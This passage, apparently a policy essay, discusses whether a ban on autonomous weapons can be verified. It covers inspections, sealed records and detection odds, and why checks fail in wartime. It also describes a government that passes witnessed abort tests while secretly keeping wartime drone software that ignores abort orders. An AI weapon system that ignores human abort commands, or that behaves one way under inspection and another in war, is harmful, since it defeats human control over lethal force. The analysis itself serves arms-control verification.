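Fujimoto and Benz's argument is more convincing about how a model will behave than about whether a person can stop it. Nobody can prove that a recognition model will never mistake a farm lorry for a missile launcher. But an inspector doesn't need to understand the model to see a munition turn back when its operator orders it to. A promise to keep a weapon governable is therefore easier to check than a promise that it will choose its targets well. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help build the missing tools, and do not conclude that states should give up.

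In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together be enough to verify a ban. They expect that no state would risk exposure for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". An article in War on the Rocks adds that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that arms control has been possible in both tense and calm periods.

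Coe and Vaynman's theory gives this view some support, because checks need only make the risk of being caught outweigh the temptation to cheat. In the worked model, raising the yearly chance of detection from 2 to 10 per cent makes a state resist a temptation five times as large. Witnessed tests and a few whistleblowers might well raise the chance of detection that much in peacetime.

Autonomy already brings military benefits. If it improves a drone's hit rate as much as Bondar estimated for Ukraine, an army facing jamming has a great deal to gain from cheating. Most of the checks also stop working in wartime, when that gain is largest, because foreign witnesses go home, nobody inspects the seals, and jamming leaves gaps in the sealed records.

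Partial checks can also mislead. A government that passes a witnessed test every year may earn more trust than it deserves. Its rival may then prepare for drones that obey abort orders, when the government already has separate wartime software that ignores them. Inspectors could reduce this danger by certifying only what they saw, for example that 30 munitions turned back on a particular day, and letting each government judge how well that predicts what would happen in a war.
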